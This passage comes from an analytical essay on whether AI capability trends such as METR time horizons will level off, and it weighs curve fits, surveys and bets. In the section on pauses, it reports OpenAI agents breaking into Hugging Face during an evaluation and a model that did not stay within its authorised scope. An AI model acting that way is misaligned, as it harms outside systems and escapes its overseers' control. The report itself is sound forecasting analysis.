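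The same effect applies to the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on a test that almost every model fails can only go up, and researchers designed this one around what models were bad at, so general ability may have improved much more slowly. But choosing hard tests can't explain why machines pass them so soon afterwards.

Researchers also prefer tasks that they can score quickly and objectively, unlike managing a team for a year or bringing up a child. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to score, so benchmarks probably contain too many of the things that machines are good at learning.

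Some test scores overstate a system's ability. Mitchell describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 but much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in that data. Systems can also score well by relying on shortcuts. A neural network from 2018 was very accurate at recognising malignant skin lesions in photographs, partly because doctors had more often placed a ruler beside the malignant ones.

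Errors in a test can make scores too low. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In the worst case, if every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, and models' progress would have appeared to level off as they approached that score.

### Predictions that failed

Predictions of when computers would beat people at games have been badly wrong in both directions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Computers took 39 years to beat the champion in a match, and 48 to get a higher rating than any person. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took about twenty.

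Predictions that machines will never do something have often been wrong too, including Landgrebe and Smith's about conversation and Carlini's about long, coherent texts. Others are harder to check. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training lasted until the heat death of the universe. This is the asymptote view applied to one kind of training. But developers now also train their models on images and by trial and error, so even if today's systems reached human-level intelligence, that would not prove LeCun and Browning wrong about language alone.

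Counting failed predictions won't settle whether optimists or skeptics about machine intelligence are right. A prediction that machines will do a task by a certain date fails if they miss that date, even if they succeed later, as they did at chess. But a prediction that machines will never do a task fails only when a machine does it, so even a false one won't be refuted until then.

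## Can the data show that progress is about to level off?

Past data can show that a trend has already bent, but they are a poor guide to whether it is about to bend. A sigmoid's early stages look almost exactly like exponential growth, which has no ceiling. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to the best-known series of AI measurements and concluded that the trend had bent in June 2025, but the next models scored far above their curve.

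### Why the ceiling is hard to see in advance

Let $E$ be the value that unlimited exponential growth would have reached by some date. A standard sigmoid with the same early growth and a ceiling of $L$ has reached

$$y = \frac{E}{1 + E/L}$$

As long as $E$ is small compared with $L$, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the sigmoid follows the exponential.

| Unlimited exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 |
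|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.76 | 4.98 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 47.6 |
| 500 | 83.3 | 333 |

In the first row, one ceiling is ten times as high as the other, but the two readings differ by less than 5%. A forecaster who knew the exponential exactly and measured 4.76 could calculate that the ceiling was 100. A measurement 5% too high would be 5, which implies no ceiling, and one 5% too low would imply a ceiling of 47. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, which makes the ceiling even less certain.

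METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, are much less precise than that. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the models attempt the same tasks, but METR (2026) warns in a note on the measure's limitations that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

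Suppose researchers can tell two values apart only if one is at least twice the other. The two sigmoids in the table don't differ by that much until the exponential would have reached 125. By then the lower one is at 56, already past its inflection point at 50. Measuring many models would help, since independent errors partly cancel out, but a forecaster with data this noisy will usually recognise the bend only after it has happened.

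The total number of cases in an epidemic typically follows a sigmoid, and Astral Codex Ten notes that people can forecast it if they know how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to be cured and how many people can catch it. The case count alone is not enough. When unlimited growth would have produced 100 cases, a sigmoid gives 99 in a town of 10,000 people and 99.99 in a city of a million. Forecasters know that the town's outbreak will end sooner because they know its population, which they couldn't work out from the first hundred cases, and nobody has an equivalent figure for machine learning.

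### The trend in METR's time horizons

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to METR's measurements and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The fit was very close. They predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

Later models have continued the trend. Apart from the figure for GPT-2, these rounded estimates come from Lee:

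| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 7.1 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. The last figure depends heavily on one noisy measurement. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months, still shorter than in either earlier period. The series therefore shows no sign of slowing up to Opus 4.6.

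### A sigmoid fitted to the same measurements

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data support a coming plateau about equally well. According to them, Kwa and colleagues had considered a sigmoid but dismissed it because its inflection point came out far in the future. Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted this curve:

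$$h = \gamma \cdot \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the model's release date, $\sigma$ is the standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The estimated inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

They also proposed an explanation. Language models had first improved through larger size and more data, until that became too expensive. Then developers began training models to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and this second technology kept horizons growing. Their two-part model multiplies the contributions:

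$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

The function $b$ describes the base model, and $r$ describes reasoning and is zero for models without it. In the preferred version, both functions are sigmoids. The estimated inflection point of $b$ is 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and that of $r$ is 6 June 2026. On this account, horizons will level off soon after the second date unless somebody invents a third technology.

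Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids can look exponential for a long time. If three equally steep sigmoids take off one after another, their product grows like $e^{3x}$ while all three are in their early phase. After the first flattens, it grows roughly like $e^{2x}$, then like $e^{x}$, and then it stops growing. In this simplified version, growth slows each time a technology matures. METR's data do not show this gradual slowdown, because the doubling times have become shorter. The two-part model can still fit the data if reasoning improved more steeply than base models did.

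The researchers compared the curves by calculating the average squared difference between each curve and METR's estimates. These averages must be in squared minutes, because no horizon in the data was longer than a few hours. The square root of each average gives the typical gap, in minutes, between that curve and the estimates.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss in minutes |
|---|---|---|
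| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the table doesn't compare the models fairly. The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error, but they fitted it by minimising exactly that error. METR minimised a different error, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models in a third way, from AI models' success rates on individual tasks. The fitting method can matter a lot. Both exponential versions assume growth without a ceiling, yet one has more than eight times the error of the other.

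The researchers list other weaknesses in their analysis. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and the two-part models have more adjustable numbers than METR's. Nobody has confirmed that base ability and reasoning multiply, and training data, network design and many other things also improved over the same years. The researchers describe continued exponential growth as plausible and present their analysis as an alternative to METR's forecast rather than a refutation.

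### Why hours and logarithms give different curves

METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, whether the horizon is short or long. Ge and colleagues fitted their single sigmoid to the horizon itself, which gives equal weight to equal errors in minutes.

Suppose a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 8 minutes when the estimate is 4, and GPT-5's at 10% above its estimate of 137 minutes. The errors are 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 13.7 for GPT-5. Their squares are 16 and 188, so the GPT-5 error counts almost twelve times as much. Measured in doublings, the errors are 1 and 0.14, and after squaring, the GPT-4 error counts about 53 times as much.

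Models from before late 2024 therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, because their horizons were so short that even an error of several hundred per cent is only a few minutes. The fit depends mostly on about a year of data from the newest models. Over such a short period, growth in minutes looks roughly like a straight line, and a sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best-fitting sigmoid will tend to have its inflection point in the middle of that year.

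It is better to fit the logarithms of the time horizons than the horizons in minutes, because METR's uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon. An error of 14 minutes is enormous for GPT-4 but trivial for GPT-5, whose horizon nobody can measure that precisely. A fit in minutes lets small fluctuations among the newest models determine where the curve levels off. Fitting the logarithms prevents this without ruling out a sigmoid, since a real slowdown would show up there too.

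METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a further reason for not fitting a sigmoid, which is that small differences in the data can lead to wildly different asymptotes when only the early part of the curve is available. It also calls a sigmoid a poor fit because METR has seen no evidence of slowing. This second argument is weaker, because a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling fits an exponential trend as well as an exponential does. The lack of slowing is therefore no evidence against such a sigmoid.

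### What METR measured next

Ge and colleagues' inflection date of mid-2025 implies that their curve levels off at a horizon of around four hours, though they don't emphasise this. This kind of sigmoid is at exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point, and METR estimated at the time that the best models had horizons of about two hours.

Even that number depends on assuming that the slowdown mirrors the speed-up. The Gompertz curve, another common S-shaped curve, has its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling, so with the same inflection point it would level off at about five and a half hours.

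The preprint's 15 models don't include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published a horizon for it in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. METR's current estimate for Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, more than three times the implied ceiling. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours.

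These numbers are not perfectly comparable with those Ge and colleagues used, because METR has revised its method. In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR 2026). The change raised the estimate for GPT-5 from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. A METR (2026) analysis from the same month found that errors in the tasks' lengths probably inflate the horizons of the most capable models. By one approach, those horizons should be about 30% lower, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

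A 30% reduction, together with a rough adjustment for the new tasks based on GPT-5's results, would bring Opus 4.6 down from 12 hours to about 6.4, well above the implied ceiling of about four hours. A 60% reduction with the same adjustment would bring it to about 3.7 hours, just under the ceiling. Someone defending the single sigmoid could therefore still reconcile it with Opus 4.6 by assuming the worst case for the measurement, but Mythos would be harder to reconcile with it.

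Mythos is also where METR's series stopped being informative. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228 tasks. To locate a model's limit, researchers need tasks that it usually fails, and too few of METR's tasks were that hard for Mythos. If every later model had scored "at least 16 hours", the chart would have shown a flat line whatever the models could do, because the test has a ceiling, like the 100% limit on a percentage score.

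The two-part model is more likely than the single sigmoid to fit later data, since it places the second inflection point in June 2026. Growth slows after an inflection point but doesn't stop, so testing that projection requires measurements from well after that month.

In November METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau that began in mid-2025, but it doesn't yet exclude one that follows an inflection in mid-2026.

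Nguyen and Fithian showed that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, and they warn that the same could happen elsewhere on the scale. Such a flat stretch would make progress seem to speed up when ability was rising at its usual pace. If tasks of 50 hours turn out to be much harder for AI than tasks of 20 hours, horizons will instead seem to level off, even though ability is still rising at that pace.

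Ge and colleagues presented a later version of their argument in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The preprint's title had asked whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, and the subtitle of the new paper, *Position*, says they are not. The abstract repeats that a sigmoid fitted to METR's "current data" has already passed its inflection point, but it doesn't mention any of the models that exceeded the curve. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. A simple one would be to publish a curve and then score it only on later models, a test on which the single sigmoid did badly.

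### Have people called the bend too early before?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the Astral Codex Ten essay that proposed Lindy's law as the default for AI, lists this sigmoid first among bends that people announced too soon. The second example is official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that installations would level off, but installations kept growing at the same rate. The third is United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which kept showing the decline flattening out, but it continued.

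The essay accepts that every exponential trend ends. Birth rates, for example, can't fall below zero, and South Korea's may have stopped falling in the past year. But the essay criticizes forecasters for predicting that a trend will level off just as they are writing, with no evidence in the data for that timing.

The list has an obvious weakness as evidence about AI, because it contains only trends that continued. Airspeed records, which the essay itself charts, are a trend that stopped. Propellers gave way to jets, each generation reached its limit, and the record has stood at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Extrapolating the earlier gains would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

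Failed predictions that a trend is about to level off also accumulate simply because the trend lasts. Suppose a trend lasts twenty years, one forecaster says every year that it will end within the next twelve months, and another says every year that it won't. The first will be wrong nineteen times and the second only once. We can learn almost nothing from that record about whether the current year is the trend's last, though it is a good reason to ignore the first forecaster's intuition that growth has gone on too long.

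### Where the Lindy estimate comes from

The essay's 22% chance that AI's trend ends within two years comes from a short calculation. Suppose we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, $u$, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If $T$ years have passed, the trend's whole life is $T/u$. It will last at least $t$ more years if $T/u$ is at least $T + t$, and the probability of that is

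$$P = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

Counting from 2019, $T$ is 7, so the chance of at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance of an earlier end is 22%. The essay gives the example of a geyser. If we read on a sign that it last erupted ten minutes ago and we know nothing else about geysers, the chance that it will stay quiet for the next hour is 10/70, or 14%.

The formula is reliable only if we are observing the trend at a random moment. A passer-by might come across a geyser at random, but people start asking when AI progress will end because it has become spectacular and expensive. If people usually notice booms late, the formula overestimates the chance that progress will continue. The essay doesn't argue that AI's trend resembles the geyser in this respect. It relies on the premise that we know nothing better.

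The choice of starting date matters even more. Starting from 2017, which the essay also mentions, would raise the chance of two more years to 9/11, or 82%. But the essay's rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and there is good evidence that it changed when reasoning models arrived. When the essay came out in May 2026, about 20 months had passed since o1-preview. The formula then gives a 20/44 chance, or 45%, that the faster trend will last another two years, so it is slightly more likely than not to end within that time. That wouldn't necessarily mean a plateau, because progress could return to its earlier rate or speed up again.

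We also know more about AI than the passer-by knows about geysers, including that its growth has depended on rapidly rising investment. Genewein and colleagues estimated that investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, and seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 610. This makes another seven years of the same trend less likely than the formula suggests, unless cheaper hardware, better algorithms or AI researchers replace some of the money. According to the essay, explicit models of these factors are better than Lindy's law, and forecasters who build them expect the current rate of scaling to be possible for another few years.

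The estimate is still useful against anyone who predicts that AI will level off within a year only because all exponentials end. That premise is true of every trend in every year. With seven years elapsed, the formula gives a 1/8 chance that AI will level off within the next year.

### The straighter trend of the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen roughly in a straight line over the same period. This chart and METR's exponential show essentially the same picture, as the post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, although progress looks much calmer on the straight line. Similarly, when Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate each system's ability directly, without converting it to human working time, their results were almost identical to METR's estimates after a simple rescaling.

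A slowdown is easier to see when the trend is a straight line. If the yearly gain in the index shrinks, the line bends downwards, and nobody has to decide whether to fit hours or their logarithms.

If the pace of progress has changed so far, it has increased. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and a programming test called WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted models from the next six months, then added a data point and repeated this. This is a fairer test than the one in the Pennsylvania paper because it judges each curve only on data that the curve was not fitted to.

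On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't concentrated on. However, Epoch also has little WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

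None of the eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch wanted to know whether progress had sped up, and it restricted most of the curves to bending upwards. The study therefore doesn't show how well a sigmoid would have fit the data. But the broken straight line and the pair of lines could both have fit a marked slowdown.

Measurements since then conflict on whether progress has sped up again. In May 2026 Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the trend on the Epoch index, though it had seemed to break METR's chart. In November the blogger thezvi described a METR investigation inside Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration is clear only if the data include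 models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, one can still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the trend is otherwise unchanged.

The investigation reportedly found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This would count against an imminent plateau, and it is evidence about causes, which a curve can't provide. But according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

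### Could a plateau hide outside the tests?

All of these trends come mainly from tasks that a computer can score, most of them in programming and mathematics. Progress could continue on these tasks while levelling off on others.

Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, and that without data for 95% or 99% success, nobody knows whether the horizons at those levels will keep rising. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that it expects a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in similar ways. But METR also reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do, rather than from chance failures spread evenly over all of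 them. If 2% of tasks at every length were ones that models never learned to do, the 50% horizon could grow forever without any model reaching a 99% horizon. METR's chart wouldn't show this limit, which would fit the asymptote view.

Some kinds of task are far behind. According to METR, time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in the real world. This lag doesn't necessarily mean progress has leveled off, because METR found similar exponential trends in other domains. If screen-based horizons double every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap amounts to a delay of about two years.

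The most direct evidence of slower growth comes from records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. The tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. Naam concludes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real work.

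He makes a good case that the level of METR's horizons doesn't carry over to office work. His evidence about growth is weaker, because it covers only four months at one company, and employees may hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hold the success rate down. Slower growth also wouldn't show that progress is about to level off.

In its November update, METR also tried to measure judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. If machine learning is levelling off below human level, it could plausibly be on tasks like these, which are hard to score and therefore hard to train for. But a single round of poor results can't show whether models are stuck or have only begun to improve. Finding out will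 require testing several generations of models on the same tasks.

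## Which forecasting questions would separate the two positions?

If machines are still below human level in 2100, or at any later date, that would not refute the crossing claim or confirm the asymptote view, because they might get there later. Only a machine reaching human level would settle the matter, since it would prove the asymptote view wrong.

In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus says that he publicly disputed this and that an investor then offered to raise the bet to ten million dollars. A table of forecasts in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Musk's date as the end of 2026. Musk had moved his deadline by a year without having to give up the claim that AI would become smarter than any one human.

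Each side's forecasts can be tested within a few years only if they name a task, a level of performance and a deadline. "Machines will eventually match lawyers" is too vague. A testable version is that by the end of 2028, judges who don't know who wrote what will rate one system's legal briefs at least as highly as those of lawyers with ten years' experience. If this forecast fails, the crossing claim could still be true, because the deadline may have been too early. But people should then be somewhat less confident in the claim, and we can calculate how much.

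### How much one answer should change a forecaster's mind

Suppose an observer gives the crossing claim a probability of $p$. People who accept the claim give some event a probability of $a$, and people who hold the asymptote view give it $b$. If the event happens, the observer's new probability for the crossing claim should be

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If it doesn't happen, $1-a$ and $1-b$ replace $a$ and $b$.

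A good forecasting question is about an event to which the two sides give very different probabilities. If one side gives an event a 70% chance and the other gives it 20%, an observer who starts out 50% confident that the first side is right should move to 78% if the event happens and to 27% if it doesn't. If the two sides had instead given it 90% and 80%, its happening would have moved the observer only to 53%.

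Many impressive-sounding achievements would not separate the two positions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that language models will level off, but also that by the end of 2027 AI will beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* includes mastering new video games among ten tasks in a bet between Marcus and Brundage about AI progress. Success at that task would count against Marcus in the bet, but not against somebody who predicted both the success and the levelling off. *My AI Predictions for 2027* also predicts that people will have "broadly acknowledged" a plateau in language models, which is hard to score because nobody has said whose acknowledgement counts.

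A question should also resolve soon enough for people to learn from the answer, and it shouldn't depend on a scale that runs out. METR's time horizons have already had that problem, because most of the tasks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. A less obvious problem is that AGI would have an "infinite" time horizon, according to an appendix by Kwa and colleagues, because a system that could do everything experts do at a given success rate could do tasks of any length. They conclude that the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system appeared.

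On that definition, a horizon that doubled every four months forever would never reach human level, because it would always be finite. Someone could therefore accept METR's trend in full and still hold the asymptote view. But if people also become less reliable on longer tasks, human level corresponds to a finite horizon. In either case, a forecast about horizons bears on the dispute only if it includes a human result for comparison.

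### When people stop on purpose

A forecasting question about what machine learning can do may get the wrong answer because developers chose to pause their work. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

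Suppose somebody had asked whether OpenAI would, by the end of October, release a model that beat a certain human score, and the answer had depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. The question would have resolved to "no", although no training method had reached a limit. The delay was short, because GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November, but a legal ban could last for decades.

Halts like these weaken the evidence when an event doesn't happen, but not when it does. In the earlier example, the two sides gave an event chances of 70% and 20%. If both sides think there is a 30% chance that a halt will prevent it, those chances fall to 49% and 14%. The observer still moves from 50% to 78% if the event happens. If it doesn't, the observer moves only to 37% instead of 27%, because a halt might be the reason.

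To reduce this problem, question writers can extend the deadline by the length of any announced pause at a leading company, count unreleased models that outside evaluators have tested, and cancel the question if governments ban the relevant training. Under a related rule in Marcus and Brundage's bet, judges should ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest could mean a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it.

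These exceptions have to be narrow. The asymptote view roughly predicts that investors will stop paying because larger models bring hardly any gains, so that outcome shouldn't cancel a question. Even OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't purely a choice, since Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Employers expect people to stay within theirs, so a model that can't do this lacks something many jobs require. Such a model should still count in a question about solving mathematics problems, but its breaches should count as failures in a question about working unsupervised in an office.

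### Surveys of when AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

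If that happens, the experts' median forecasts are a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. They put the chance of it happening at all at 80%, so the overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

This question would separate the two positions very slowly. Somebody who adopted the experts' numbers and saw no AGI by 2039 should lower their estimate of the chance of AGI before 2100 from 80% to 75%. If there were still none in 2065, after almost forty years of waiting, the estimate should be 50%.

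The remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives after 2100, systems that cost too much to run, and a ban, so it isn't the probability that the asymptote view is right. Even a "yes" wouldn't refute the strict asymptote view, because a system could meet the definition while failing a tenth of the tasks in every occupation.

The panel's own judgement also decides the result, which can confuse forecasters. If somebody is sure that 60% of the panel will agree that AGI exists, the right answer is 100%, because the question only requires more than half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented early results from the panel, has already had to be corrected for an error involving a question that was also about panelists' views.

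A median also doesn't show which experts believe what. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from the experts' uncertainty about their own answers. It would be more useful to ask panelists which of the two positions they hold and compare the two groups' forecasts for the next few years.

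Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks for dates instead. Its question list of 26 July 2026 gave a median of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. An undated copy of the list gives 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. These medians can't separate the two positions. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of general AI by the end of 2032 and 100% eventually, while another gives 50% by then and only 55% eventually. Both have the same median, but if general AI hasn't arrived by that date, the first forecaster's numbers still imply that it certainly will, while the second's imply only a 10% chance.

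Forecasts depend on the definition of human-level intelligence and on who answers. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, while the experts' forecasts for AGI imply only about 20% by 2039. The two groups answered different questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects disagreement about the future.

People who hold the asymptote view can't honestly answer a survey that asks only for a year. The survey needs a "never" option or, as in the institute's survey, a separate question about whether AGI will arrive at all. Even then, the people who reply may be unrepresentative. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) raise this objection to the expert surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*, because people who think AGI is a meaningful topic are more likely to answer questions about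 it. In the more recent survey they discuss, only 31% responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls. If 40% of researchers thought AGI would never arrive but were half as likely to reply, only 25% of respondents would choose "never".

### Forecasts about task length

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. Both forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, the long-run pace of the 50% horizon. On 8 May, METR added Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

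Many forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon the next increase would come. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee admits that their own prediction for 2026 was also too low. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. But quick progress is compatible with both positions.

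The panel's longer forecast is more useful. The median expert gives a 50% chance that the 80% horizon will reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters say 2028 and the public says 2037. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would bring the horizon to eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts seem to expect progress to slow, or to doubt that METR's tests will be able to measure it. An eight-hour result by the end of 2027 would be evidence against an early plateau, but not against one at a higher level.

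The small number of tasks limits how much such a result can show. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in METR's original set took people one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. Each task is about 7% of the tasks in that range, so developers could noticeably raise a model's score by training it on a few similar problems.

*Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?*, a question on a prediction market, has better resolution rules than most. The rules specify the measure and a starting date, and they allow data from a successor to METR if its method is demonstrably equivalent. The market's probability of a "yes" was 69%. The question's weakness is that one doubling does not show how many more will follow.

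Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has a $250 bet with a critic who expects task lengths to grow much more slowly than an exponential. The critic has specific reasons for expecting a slowdown soon, rather than a sigmoid fitted to the data. This is a more direct disagreement about the trend, but growth slower than exponential can still eventually pass every level. For example, if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before, the first ten doublings take about 25 years and the next ten take about 345.

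### Bets on human-level tasks

Marcus and Brundage made their bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity that the winner chooses. Brundage would give $20,000 and Marcus would give $2,000.

At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 10/11, or 91%. Marcus would need only a 9% chance, so we can infer little about his view from the odds. They are also weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they seem, because both men promised to donate their share whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

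The bet usefully names its tasks in advance, sets a deadline and rules out using ten completely separate systems, but overall it is too hard for our purpose. Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following a film's plot, and two require a professional's skill, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases. The other four are at the limits of human ability, including a Pulitzer-standard book, an Oscar-standard screenplay and a Nobel-standard discovery.

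Brundage needs at least two of those four to win. He could lose even if AI matched skilled people at the other six, so a win for Marcus wouldn't show that machines had stayed below human level. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence that machines had reached human level at most tasks. It wouldn't settle the strict version, because AI could still fail at two of the ten and the list leaves out physical work.

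An older bet concerns the Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who predicted that no machine would pass by 2029. On Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 525 forecasters put the chance at 85% in October 2025.

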